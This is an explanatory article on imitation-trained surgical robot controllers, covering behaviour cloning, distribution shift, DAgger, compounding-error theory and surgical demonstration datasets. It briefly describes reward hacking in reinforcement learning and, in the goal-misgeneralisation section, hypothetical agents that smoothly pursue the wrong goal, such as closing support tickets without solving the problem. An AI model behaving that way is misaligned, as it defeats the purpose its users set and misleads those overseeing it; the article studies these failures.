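# Surgical robots trained on many surgeons' demonstrations, and how imitation-trained policies fail outside their training data

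## How a surgical robot learns from recorded operations

Imitation learning builds a surgical robot's controller from recordings of people operating. Engineers store the camera footage and instrument movements, then train a model to produce similar movements in similar scenes. Research groups have used this method to make robots pick up needles, tie sutures and cut the duct of a gallbladder, all in laboratories. But any set of recordings covers a limited range of patients, tissues and instruments, and it is hard to predict how the robot will behave outside that range. Software agents that learn from records of people working at a computer have the same problem.

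### Surgery by remote control

Most surgical robots are teleoperated, meaning that a person controls them from a distance, usually from across the room. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes a typical system in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*. The surgeon sits at a console and looks through a three-dimensional endoscope, a slim camera inserted through a small incision. A bedside cart carries three or four jointed arms that hold the camera and instruments and follow the surgeon's hand movements. The FDA adds that such a device is not actually a robot, because it "cannot perform surgery without direct human control". The best-known example is the da Vinci, which surgeons have used in more than 20 million procedures, according to its maker, Intuitive (2026).

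Researchers grade surgical robots on a scale from Level 0, no autonomy, to Level 5, where no surgeon takes part. At Level 1 the surgeon is in continuous control. A Level 2 robot carries out a preprogrammed action for one task, and a Level 3 robot also plans for the individual patient, with the surgeon reviewing the plan. A Level 4 robot does more than this under a surgeon's supervision. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, searched FDA records from 2015 to the end of 2023 and found 49 surgical robots. Of these, 42 were at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. Of the three at Level 3, one mills bone for joint replacements, one takes prostate biopsies and one harvests hair follicles.

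The grading is not settled. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put robotic bone milling at Level 4 because the machine, rather than the surgeon's hand, removes the tissue. They also point out that this kind of autonomy is programmed rather than learned, a distinction that matters more here than the level. An engineer wrote the milling sequence and can inspect it. Lee and colleagues did find machine learning in some FDA-listed products, where it helped with tasks such as steering the camera and taking measurements.

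In late 2026, surgeons control operations in hospitals, apart from a few programmed steps that they supervise, and controllers trained by imitation are experimental. Intuitive describes "supervised autonomy", in which the surgeon would keep control and accountability, as a longer-term vision. *From the operating room to the cloud*, a review of October 2026, calls the evidence on surgical subtasks performed by AI predominantly preclinical. *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which assembled the largest open collection of medical robot recordings, states that animal studies must come before anyone considers its controller for use in people. Experiments with imitation-trained controllers mostly use phantoms (artificial models of tissue or organs) and ex vivo tissue (taken from a dead animal or removed from the body). Tests in vivo, in a living animal or patient, are much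 rarer. Shared autonomy might reach hospitals sooner than full automation. In this arrangement, a learned controller does part of the work while the surgeon makes some of the decisions and can take over.

### From recording to movement

Every command in teleoperated surgery passes through a computer, so in principle the robot can log its own use. In practice, *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains, regulators and manufacturers restrict access to the motion data of hospital machines. Many groups therefore work with the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), a da Vinci robot whose control system is open to researchers. *SurgiPose* (2025) uses a typical set-up: an arm with six degrees of freedom, a stationary endoscope, and a small second camera mounted on the instrument.

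Chen and colleagues, for example, teleoperated a dVRK to grasp and lift a suture needle from a practice pad 1,000 times, frequently changing the lighting and the positions of the pad, needle and instrument. Each recording is a demonstration, which is a record of what was seen and done while a person performed a task. Each recording contains synchronized endoscope images, instrument camera images and robot motion.

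Software then splits each demonstration into pairs of observations and actions. Here, an observation consists of the two camera images at a given instant and a label naming the task. Eight numbers represent the action the operator took at that instant. Three give the displacement of the instrument tip, four encode its rotation and one gives the angle of the jaws. The displacement is relative to the tip's current position, so a policy does not have to learn the geometry of each robot's joints.

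Next comes training. A policy is the learned rule that turns the current observation into the next action, and behaviour cloning means training a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the demonstrator's observation. If $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, $a_t$ the recorded action and $f_\theta$ a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$, training looks for the weights that minimise

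$$\sum_t L\big(f_\theta(o_t),\, a_t\big),$$

where $L$ measures how far the predicted movement lies from the recorded one. The formula contains no term for whether the needle ends up in the jaws. A policy gets a good score by moving as the operator moved, frame by frame, in the operator's own scenes. For this reason a low error on demonstrations held back from training is a poor guide to success on the robot, as Nelson and colleagues note.

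At run time, the network takes a pair of camera images and outputs a movement, which the robot's controller carries out. The cameras then capture the changed scene, and those images become the next input. One of the networks that Chen and colleagues used predicts 60 steps at a time, which is two seconds of motion at the recording rate of 30 frames a second. The robot executes 20 of those steps, or about two-thirds of a second of motion, before the network gets new images. A trial counts as a success if the robot grasps the needle and lifts it within 40 seconds.

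### Three families of policy

The network in that example is an Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), a small model that predicts short sequences of movements, or chunks, rather than single ones. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues designed it for cheap two-armed robots doing fiddly jobs such as threading cable ties (*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, 2023). They used chunks to limit how much small errors build up over time, since predicting less often leaves fewer points at which a new error can enter.

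A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of movements that suits the current images. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) introduced the method, which works well for tasks that can be done correctly in several ways. If half the operators approach a needle from the left and half from the right, a policy that averages them may head for the middle, while a diffusion policy can approach from one side.

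Vision-language-action models are much larger. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) defines them as models that take camera images and a written instruction as input and directly output movement commands. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes how developers usually take most of the network from a model pretrained on images and text. They then train it on robot demonstrations, hoping that general knowledge about objects and scenes will carry over.

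All three can learn from pooled demonstrations, which combine recordings from several people, sites or machines into one training set. Nelson and colleagues' collection draws on more than 50 institutions.

### Software agents, and learning by trial and error

A language-model agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out many steps, such as opening pages, running commands and filling in forms. It can learn from demonstrations in the same way as a surgical robot. The recording contains the text or screen contents at each step of a person's work and the click or command that followed. Training adjusts the model to predict that action from what came before it. Some robot models also learn to predict movements the way language models learn to predict text. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model described in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026),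 converts each dimension of a robot's movement into discrete tokens and learns to predict the next token.

However, an agent normally has the record of its earlier steps in its input, while the needle policy works from the current images alone. Many mistakes on a computer can be undone, unlike cutting a duct. Developers also tend to train agents further with reinforcement learning, so few commercial agents are trained by imitation alone.

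Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) attributes the method's appeal for surgery to the shortage of expert recordings. The method's characteristic weakness is reward hacking, in which the policy finds a shortcut that earns the reward but defeats the clinical purpose. Simulators are also imperfect. In the seven studies the paper found that ran the same task in simulation and on a real robot, success rates were up to 50 percentage points lower on the robot, though in one comparison they were ten points higher. The paper's search, which ran to March 2026, found no case of a policy trained this way operating autonomously inside a human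 patient. The most important difference from imitation is that a policy learning by trial and error encounters its own mistakes during training, whereas a behaviour-cloned policy is trained only on situations its demonstrators encountered.

### Four kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in a policy's training data and those it encounters in use. The term covers several different problems, and a fix for one may not help with another.

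Sometimes only the appearance of a task changes. Chen and colleagues moved their needle task from the practice pad to pig liver and gallbladder, and then to chicken breast with fake blood. The needle is the same and the right movement is nearly the same, but the images look unlike most of what the operators recorded on the pad. A software agent faces a similar change when a website gets new colours and icons but every button keeps its function.

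A change of anatomy or task structure is harder because the correct action changes. In gallbladder removal, the surgeon has to clip and cut two small tubes, the cystic duct and the cystic artery. Chen and colleagues ran a cutting test on specimens that included some in which the two tubes had swapped places and others in which surrounding tissue still partly hid them. Similarly, a software agent that learned to refund orders paid by card would need a different sequence of steps for an order paid half by card and half by voucher, even if each screen looks familiar.

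The state of the instrument or interface can also change. Cables drive the joints of da Vinci instruments and stretch with use. Nelson and colleagues report that wear shifted the motion of their instruments over a long series of tests, and that they had to replace the instrument cameras with ones that had slightly different optics. On a worn instrument, the same command puts the tip in a slightly different place, even though the endoscope view may look ordinary. A software agent faces a similar problem when a tool starts returning dates with the day and month reversed, or when a login expires halfway through a job.

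These three come from the world and count as external shift. The fourth kind, self-induced shift, occurs when the policy's own errors carry it into states that no demonstrator visited. For example, the jaws might close three millimetres short of the needle. Skilled operators seldom miss like that, so the recordings contain few images of shut, empty jaws beside a needle, and the policy has little data on which to base its next prediction. A software agent has the same problem when it saves a file in the wrong folder, then lists that folder and gets contents that appear in none of its demonstrations.

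Researchers have two common ways of filling this gap in the data. One is on-policy correction, in which an expert supplies labels for the states that the learned policy itself reaches. *FlowScope* (2026) ran a needle policy on the robot and collected 341 corrections at the moments when the policy began to miss. The other is to record recovery demonstrations, as *SRT-H* (2025) did for its gallbladder robot. In these, the operator deliberately misses a grasp or misaligns the gripper, then shows how to correct it. On-policy correction covers the errors a particular policy actually makes, but it requires a working policy and an expert on hand. Recovery demonstrations can be included in the data from the start, but someone has to guess which errors will occur.

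In a real operation, different kinds of shift will occur together. If blood on the tissue makes the policy misjudge depth and miss the needle, it then faces an external and a self-induced shift at once. Tests often combine kinds of shift too. When Nelson and colleagues tested their suturing policies on a new wound, they also changed the lighting, so either change could have caused any loss of performance.

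### Losing the skill or pursuing the wrong goal

A policy can fail on an unfamiliar case by losing competence: it gropes, grasps at air, stalls or drifts. Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure. The policy stays competent and pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, after training in which the right and wrong goals called for the same behaviour. ("Goal" here need not imply that a small network wants anything. It is shorthand for the outcome that the behaviour reliably brings about.)

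Suppose the cystic duct, the tube to be cut, lies on the left of the picture in every recorded operation. The rules "cut the cystic duct" and "cut the tube on the left" then produce identical movements and the same training error, so the demonstrations don't favour either one. In a patient whose duct lies on the right, a policy that had learned the second rule would make a smooth, well-aimed cut through the wrong structure. A customer-service agent could fail in the same way if solving the customer's problem and closing the ticket always happened together in its demonstrations. It might then efficiently close the ticket for a problem it cannot solve.

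The two failures can be difficult to tell apart from outside. Chen and colleagues observed that policies trained only on phantoms sometimes approached the wrong tube, and attributed this to errors in locating the target and judging depth, which would make it a loss of competence. But a single wrong approach could be either failure. Telling them apart would require swapping the tubes repeatedly to see whether the errors scatter or the robot keeps going to the same wrong place. The difference also matters for supervision, because a surgeon watching for hesitation or clumsy movement has a fair chance of catching a policy that has lost its skill, but much less chance of catching one that moves smoothly towards the wrong tube.

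## What theory predicts when a copied skill leaves its training data

Most imitation learning theory deals with self-induced shift, which comes from a policy's own errors. The theorems about it are precise enough to work through with numbers. Far fewer results cover external shift, such as swapped tubes or a new kind of customer order. Most of these are recent, and they require either extra data or a policy that is allowed to stop.

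### How one slip can spoil the rest of a task

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) illustrates the problem with a racing game. A person drives some laps, software records the screen and the steering, and a model learns to predict the steering from the screen. The model predicts well, even on data held back from training, yet the car soon leaves the road. Recording more laps does not help. Eventually the model steers a little differently than the person would, and the car moves off the centre line. The screen then shows a view that hardly occurs in the recordings, so the next prediction is worse and the car drifts further.

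Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 (no harm) and 1 (the worst possible). Write $J(\pi)$ for the average total cost of a policy $\pi$, with $\pi^*$ for the expert and $\hat\pi$ for the clone. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the clone picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

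$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \epsilon T^2.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the clone can err. The probability that the clone departs from the expert at least once during the task is at most $\epsilon T$, because the probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities. Until the first departure, the clone has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in familiar states and the error rate $\epsilon$ applies. The other factor of $T$ comes from the steps after that departure. The clone may then be in states that appear in no recording, where its training error doesn't predict how it will behave. The bound therefore uses the worst case, a cost of 1 for every remaining step, which adds up to at most $T$.

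If $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 300$, which is ten seconds of surgery at 30 movements a second, the chance of a slip is at most 0.3 and a slip causes at most 300 bad steps, so the bound is 90. A policy that matches the operator 999 times in 1,000 could still average 90 bad steps out of 300. Doubling the task's length raises the bound to 360. The policy would get close to these bounds only if its slips came right at the start. If a slip is equally likely at every step and recovery is impossible, the average is about 41 bad steps in 300.

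### Corrections in the states a policy actually reaches

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite tasks in which the total error grows with $T^2$, so no proof can give plain cloning a better bound in general. An earlier remedy was to train a separate policy for each step, which is impractical for a task of 300 steps. They propose DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which became the best-known algorithm for on-policy correction.

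DAgger begins with ordinary cloning. The policy then performs the task itself, and at each step the expert supplies the action they would have taken. The system records this action but does not carry it out. It adds the new pairs of states and expert actions to the old ones, trains a new policy on all of them, and repeats the cycle. In early rounds the expert may take some of the steps, so that a poor first policy does not fill the data with states that a better one would never reach.

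To see why this helps, imagine the policy performing all $T$ steps. Now hand the last step to the expert, then the last two, and so on until the expert does everything. Each handover changes the cost only if policy and expert disagree at that step, which happens with average probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the policy reaches. When they disagree, the extra cost is at most $u$, the cost of recovering from one mistake if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Adding up the $T$ handovers gives

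$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

With $u = 1$, the bound is 0.3, compared with 90 for plain cloning. This value is appropriate when a mistake spoils only one step, such as a slight misalignment that the expert could correct with the next movement. But nobody can undo a cut through the wrong tube, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ there, which brings the bound back to $0.001 \times 300 \times 300 = 90$. On-policy correction therefore improves the bound less when mistakes are harder to reverse.

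The comparison of 90 with 0.3 also assumes that $\epsilon$ has the same value in both bounds, although it is the error rate in the expert's states in the first and in the policy's own states in the second, which may be messier and harder to learn. The full guarantee for DAgger adds a constant to $uT\epsilon$, requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, and applies to one of the policies trained along the way, not necessarily the last. It also relies on mathematical conditions that hold for simple models such as linear predictors. Bagnell reports that the method often works well where those conditions fail.

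In the experiments, far fewer rounds were enough. Ross and colleagues trained a kart-racing policy with one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds it never fell off the track. A policy trained only on the expert's laps averaged three or four falls a lap, however many laps of data it had. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. A policy trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, and no demonstration showed how to get free. With DAgger, the policy eventually learned to get free because the expert labelled those situations. The gain was much smaller in a handwriting task, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. Only a small part of the input in that task depends on the model's previous output, so errors have less effect on later predictions.

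Both bounds describe average performance relative to the expert. They assume that tasks start in the same range of situations, and that the environment responds to actions in the same way, during training and in use, so they give no guarantee for anatomy or tasks absent from the data. A policy could have an error rate of 0.001 on familiar patients and 0.5 on a patient whose cystic duct and artery have swapped places without violating either theorem. DAgger alone does not provide the missing guarantee, because the expert labels only the states that the policy reaches in the patients or phantoms used for training. A language-model agent that learns from corrections on familiar kinds of task has the same limitation.

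### Whether long tasks must carry a penalty

For years the quadratic bound was a standard argument for on-policy correction. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that plain cloning can do much better than it suggests. They studied cloning with log loss, in which the policy assigns a probability to each possible action and the training penalty is the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to the recorded action. Language models train with the same loss. For a deterministic expert, $n$ demonstrations and a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the extra cost is at most

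$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the range of the total score for the task. The number of steps does not appear. If only overall success or failure counts, $R$ is 1 and the length of the task makes no difference. If every step counts separately, $R$ equals $T$ and the penalty is linear in $T$ instead of quadratic.

The proof counts errors per run instead of per step. The probability that a run contains any disagreement between the expert and the clone is the same whichever is in control, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. Training on the expert's runs therefore directly limits errors in the clone's runs. If enough demonstrations bring disagreement down to one run in 1,000, the extra loss over 300 steps is at most 0.3, the same figure as DAgger's. The older result still holds, because a clone with an error rate of 0.001 per step may still disagree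 with the expert in up to 30% of runs, and then the bound of 90 applies. The proof changes the estimate of how many demonstrations it takes to reach a given level of error.

The theorem rests on assumptions that surgery may not meet. The set of candidate policies must contain the expert's own policy or a very close match, which is impossible if the surgeon uses information that the recording lacks. The policy must also reuse the same weights at every step, as nearly all modern networks do, or the horizon penalty can return. Finally, the theorem assumes a deterministic expert, but pooled demonstrations from two surgeons who respond differently to the same view look like those of one surgeon who chooses at random. Foster and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations needed for such an expert can again grow with $T^2$ when every step counts toward the score, even with on-policy correction.

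Their experiments agree with the theory, though under favourable conditions. On a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, lengthening the task from 50 to 500 steps did not noticeably worsen the clone's performance. When a small language model had to close brackets in the right order, errors rose with length, which they attribute to the task becoming more complex. In each case the expert and the clone had the same network architecture, so the expert's policy was certain to be among those the clone could learn, which can't be guaranteed when the expert is a human surgeon.

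Foster and colleagues also describe tasks where on-policy correction still helps greatly. An expert's first move may be very hard to copy, while a mistake in copying it is easy to correct at the next step. A policy that practises with expert feedback can learn the easy correction instead of the difficult move, which pure cloning has to learn.

### Instrument movements and typed commands

These results treat an action as either matching the expert's or not. That makes sense for a click or a word, but an instrument movement is a set of real numbers. If the surgeon moves the tip 3 millimetres and the clone moves it 3.001, the clone has made almost no error, yet the actions do not match. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a clone can come arbitrarily close to a continuous expert and still have a mismatch rate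 of 100%, so the earlier guarantees no longer apply. One has to measure the distance between the actions instead, and small deviations can then grow.

Errors can grow surprisingly fast even in stable systems, where the effect of any nudge dies away exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed tasks in such systems with experts who act smoothly and without randomness. They considered clones that are also smooth and that react only to the current state, with no randomness beyond a fixed amount of noise. On these tasks, any such clone's error in use grows at least as fast as $1.05^T$ times the best achievable training error, up to a ceiling, where $T$ is the number of steps. Over 100 steps, that factor is about 130. The result covers every method that learns such a clone from demonstrations alone.

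A simplified version shows the mechanism. Let $x_t$ be the sideways drift of an instrument tip and $a_t$ the policy's correction, with

$$x_{t+1} = \xi\rho x_t + a_t,$$

where $\rho$ is slightly more than 1 and the sign $\xi$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The expert keeps the drift at zero, so the recordings do not reveal the sign. Near zero, any smooth policy behaves like $a_t = kx_t$ for some number $k$. The drift is then multiplied at each step by $k+\rho$ in one case and $k-\rho$ in the other, and whatever $k$ is, at least one of these has size $\rho$ or more. If $\rho = 1.05$, the drift grows by at least 5% a step in one of the two cases. (This toy system is unstable even without a policy. The full proof uses pairs of two-dimensional systems that settle down when left alone, so it is the clone's mistaken corrections that destabilise them.) In simulations of the harder system, random movements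 ended up doing better than every learned policy, and the clone's performance got worse during training while its error on held-out demonstrations improved.

The theorem does not cover policies that choose randomly in a way that depends on the state, or that commit to several movements at once. Many surgical policies do one or the other, so the theorem does not fully separate them from software agents, whose errors in copying discrete actions grow at most polynomially with the length of the task. Simple cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path and the expert reliably steers back to it. Recovery demonstrations are a rough way to get some of that spread. If the demonstrations lack it and the system is unstable when left alone, there are tasks on which no method that learns from demonstrations alone can prevent exponential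 growth. Converting movements into tokens, as some vision-language-action models do, does not remove the risk, because the rounding errors can also compound. The simulated walker of Foster and colleagues had continuous actions but showed no exponential growth, so the worst case need not be typical.

Text errors can still do harm under the polynomial bound. Ross and colleagues cite an example with purely discrete outputs in which mistakes grow quadratically. By its formula, an error rate of 0.001 leads to about 37 mistakes in 300 steps. A single wrong command can also delete a folder, whereas a movement error usually has to grow before it does damage. The difference in theory is therefore mainly a reason to expect instruments to drift gradually and agents to go wrong suddenly, and it isn't evidence that agents are safer.

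### Why committing to several movements helps

*SurgVIL*'s needle policy carries out a chunk of movements before it takes in new images. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains mathematically why such chunks can help. During a chunk the policy cannot react to its own errors, so in a stable system those errors fade instead of feeding back. Fairly short chunks are enough to keep errors from growing exponentially, and the resulting bound on error does not depend on task length.

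Experiments suggest that chunking also helps for other reasons. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 90 simulated manipulation tasks, with 50 human demonstrations per task. They compared chunking with policies that chose a single movement at every step from an image taken several steps earlier. The delayed policies did as well or better. This counts against the usual explanation, which Zhao and colleagues gave for ACT, that chunks help by reducing the number of decisions.

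Part of the benefit of chunking seems to come from human reaction time. The demonstrators' movements were easiest to predict from what the camera had shown ten steps before. Acting on older images also reduced compounding error. In some other settings, a fixed delay did not account for the whole benefit. Lazzati and colleagues found that chunking also helped there because the model learns to predict the same movement from images of many different ages, which makes it behave like a group of models whose errors partly cancel. Running the model with randomly chosen delays worked as well as chunking in every setting they tried, including on real robots.

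A robot that executes actions in chunks cannot respond to an unexpected change, such as a slipping needle or a bleeding vessel, until the current chunk ends. The stability assumption also seems more reasonable for an arm moving through free space than for a needle that has begun to tear tissue.

### Copying the wrong cue

A clone can also fail because it has learned to respond to the wrong cue. For example, suppose a car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light and the braking nearly always occur together in the recordings, so the rule "brake when the light is on" predicts the driver's actions very well. But a policy that has learned this rule doesn't stop the car, because the light stays off until the brakes are applied. A surgical policy can make a similar mistake with the visible state of its instrument's jaws.

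*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) identified a basic problem of learning from demonstrations. A recording may contain everything the expert used without showing which parts of it caused the expert's actions. Giving a cloned policy more information can therefore make it worse. For example, a driving policy that can see the dashboard has lower training error but drives badly. In a common version of the problem, the policy relies on the previous action, which usually predicts the next one well because skilled movements are smooth. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes policies that see their own recent history and learn to do little more than repeat their last action. Language-model agents also face this risk because they normally see their own earlier steps.

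Error on recorded data does not reveal causal confusion. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) note that causally confused policies predict demonstrations accurately but perform badly once they are in control. They deliberately vary the starting state to help identify features that accompany the expert's actions without causing them, then hide those features from the policy. De Haan and colleagues trained policies for many possible sets of causes and used trials in the environment to choose among them. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the demonstrator was looking. The evidence for some of these remedies comes from simple settings. Pfrommer and colleagues used two small control problems, and de Haan and colleagues tested theirs only in synthetic environments.

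Causal confusion can make a policy fail under both self-induced and external shift. Some misleading cues, such as the brake light, fail as soon as the policy takes control. Others, such as the tube being on the left, keep working until external conditions change.

### What the surgeon knew and the recording lacks

Sometimes the cause of an action is missing from the recording. A surgeon may choose a path because of a scan taken the week before, or because the tissue felt stiff. If the training data contain only endoscope images and instrument movements, the policy has to predict the choice without the reason for it.

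*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) analyses experts who act on a variable hidden from the clone. If the clone always gives the same answer in the same visible situation, it is most accurate when it picks the expert's most common action there. Suppose 100 patients look alike on camera, but scans the clone can't see lead the surgeon to go left in 70 and right in 30. The most accurate clone goes left in all 100 and is wrong in 30, and recording another 10,000 similar operations would not improve it. Visible clues can stand in for the hidden variable, but according to the paper, a clone that relies on them can fail when the relationship between the two changes. A new scanner or a different group of patients might change that relationship.

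On-policy correction cannot supply the missing information either, because an expert shown the same view would still answer left for some patients and right for others. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study learners that cannot copy the expert everywhere because their senses or bodies differ from the expert's. Such a learner has to make some mistakes, so they argue that it needs to interact with its environment as well as study demonstrations. For a surgical robot, that would probably mean practice on phantoms or in simulation.

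In some cases the missing information appeared on camera earlier. Bagnell describes a small drone that learned from a human pilot to fly through a forest. It would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then drift sideways into it while avoiding another. Memory would help, but a policy with memory can also make wrong inferences from its own past.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) explains how an agent trained by imitation can mistake its own actions for evidence. Suppose a support worker checks in a separate, unrecorded window whether each customer is entitled to a refund, and refunds only the half who are. An agent trained on the recordings can't see that window, so it refunds half its customers at random. Every refunded customer in the training data was entitled, so after issuing a refund, the agent confirms the payment and closes the case as though entitlement were 100% certain.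 The actual probability is still 50%.

Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion, and it arises only when a hidden factor influenced the expert. Without one, an agent can safely treat its past actions like any other part of the record, and the researchers expect many applications to be largely unaffected. Where there is a hidden factor, training has to teach the model to infer things about the customer only from the responses to its actions, not from the actions themselves. One way is to have an expert label what the right action would have been, much as in DAgger. A needle policy that receives only current images has no list of past actions as input, but an image of the instrument already beside one tube might mislead it in the same way.

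### Patients and tasks absent from the data

How well a policy handles external shift depends heavily on how varied its demonstrations are. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes diversity across environments and objects from repeated demonstrations under the same conditions. A policy trained on a thousand recordings of one practice pad can be very accurate on that pad while its error rate on a living gallbladder remains almost unknown.

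Some recent work tries to guarantee performance under limited changes. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) treats shift caused by the policy and shift caused by an uncertain environment as separate problems. It addresses the first with Taylor Series Imitation Learning, a training method that, according to *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025), penalises errors most heavily in the directions where feedback would amplify them. It addresses the second with a controller that adapts during use. The paper tests this approach on a drone that must avoid unsafe areas in uncertain conditions. A similar controller might compensate for a stretched cable in a surgical instrument, where the intended path stays the same and only the response to commands changes, but it could not determine which of two tubes to cut.

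*Learning When to Stop* (2026) assumes that a new environment may respond to actions in ways that differ arbitrarily from those seen in training. No policy can be guaranteed to succeed in every such environment, so the paper's policy may abstain, which in surgery would mean handing control to the surgeon. The method also needs recordings from the new environment, though they need not include an expert's actions. A hospital could collect these for a new model of instrument before using it on patients, but for a rare arrangement of the bile ducts, it might have none until the operation had begun.

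## What pooled recordings from many surgeons contain and omit

Training data include a rare arrangement of the bile ducts only if someone recorded an operation on one. Collections of surgical demonstrations have grown from about 3 hours to 780, but hours are a poor measure of variety. Two people can produce thousands of demonstrations on a few dozen organs, and hundreds of hours can come from a single make of robot.

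### From 3 hours to 780

For over a decade the standard collection was JIGSAWS (the JHU-ISI Gesture and Skill Assessment Working Set), made at Johns Hopkins University. It holds about 3 hours of da Vinci recordings from 103 bench-top trials of suturing, knot-tying and passing a needle through small metal hoops. *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery with Multimodal Attention* reports that the camera never moves or zooms, and that the standard set-up and fixed order of steps make the instrument paths similar, even across operators.

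Later collections used animal organs. The *Expanded Comprehensive Robotic Cholecystectomy Dataset (CRCD)* (2024) contains about 7 hours of gallbladder removal on pig livers, with stereo video, the motion of the arms and hand controls, and the surgeon's pedal presses. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains about 20 hours of a single phase of the same operation, the clipping and cutting of the cystic duct and artery. It divides the phase into 17 short tasks and includes more than 18,000 demonstrations, averaging about four seconds each.

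Those 18,000 demonstrations come from 34 pig gallbladders, or roughly 540 per organ. The same duct can't be cut 30 times, so the team used clips with the latch disabled and positioned the scissors around the tube without closing them. They cut the tube only in the last repetition. For the others, they edited the motion data so that the jaws appear to close. Most of the cutting demonstrations therefore contain a closing movement that nobody made, and their images don't show the tube being cut.

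Open-H-Embodiment (Open-H) is much larger. Nelson and colleagues combined 119 datasets from more than 50 institutions and 20 robot platforms, totalling 780 hours and 125,815 episodes. An episode is one recorded segment. In the four large sets of human operations, each episode lasts about a minute, so there are far more episodes than operations.

Operations on patients make up 499 of the 780 hours. Bench and phantom work accounts for 119 hours, simulation for 84 and ex vivo tissue for 75. In vivo recordings, which exclude the operations on patients, total only 3 hours, about as much as all of JIGSAWS. About one hour of the in vivo recordings shows a robot guiding the camera rather than handling tissue.

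The clinical part is also much less mixed than the list of institutions suggests. Of its 499 hours, 489 come from one manufacturer, CMR Surgical, and show operations done with its Versius robot. The other contributors together supply about 10 hours of surgery on people.

How much this imbalance matters depends on how engineers sample the pool during training. Nelson and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model, GR00T-H, on 601 hours of real surgical recordings. Versius supplied more than four-fifths of those hours, but the researchers limited it to about a fifth of the training samples, so an hour of Versius data counted for roughly a twentieth as much as an hour from elsewhere. About 40% of the samples came from Johns Hopkins. *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams* (Gamazo Tejero, Zbinden and colleagues, 2026) describes a video simulator whose starting model was also trained on Open-H, but with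 Versius making up 50% of the mixture.

### Who held the controls

| Collection | Hours | Recordings | Setting | Demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JIGSAWS | about 3 | 103 | Bench | Eight people: four novices, two intermediates, two experts |
| Expanded CRCD | about 7 | 80 | Pig organs | Surgeons, with each one's experience recorded |
| ImitateCholec | about 20 | about 18,000 | Pig organs | Two research assistants |
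| Open-H | 780 | 125,815 | Mixed, mostly operations on patients | From surgeons to engineers; no total published |

The two people who recorded ImitateCholec had no clinical role. A surgical resident trained them, and one of them made 94% of the demonstrations, so a policy trained on this collection mostly learns one person's way of moving. Chen and colleagues also took the 700 video clips for their gallbladder-cutting task from ImitateCholec, so those clips show real tissue but not a surgeon's technique.

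In Open-H, each dataset comes with a form stating the operators' skill level, with "expert surgeon" and "machine-learning researcher" as examples. The model card for NVIDIA's *GR00T-H* lists engineers, researchers, medical students and professional surgeons as operators, along with computer programs that controlled some of the robots. Surgeons presumably performed the operations on patients, but Nelson and colleagues do not report how many surgeons contributed to those recordings, including the 169 hours of prostate removals.

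More experienced surgeons may not provide better training data, at least on simple tasks. JIGSAWS allows a rough check because an observer rated every trial on a scale from 6 to 30. Participants classified themselves by their hours on surgical robots, with novices under 10 hours and experts over 100. *Motion analysis of the JHU-ISI Gesture and Skill Assessment Working Set* (Lefor, Harada and colleagues, 2020) gives average suturing ratings of 17.5 for novices, 25.1 for intermediates and 16.3 for experts. Keeping only the experts' trials would have lowered the average rating for suturing from 19.1 to 16.3 but raised it for knot-tying from 14.4 to 17.7.

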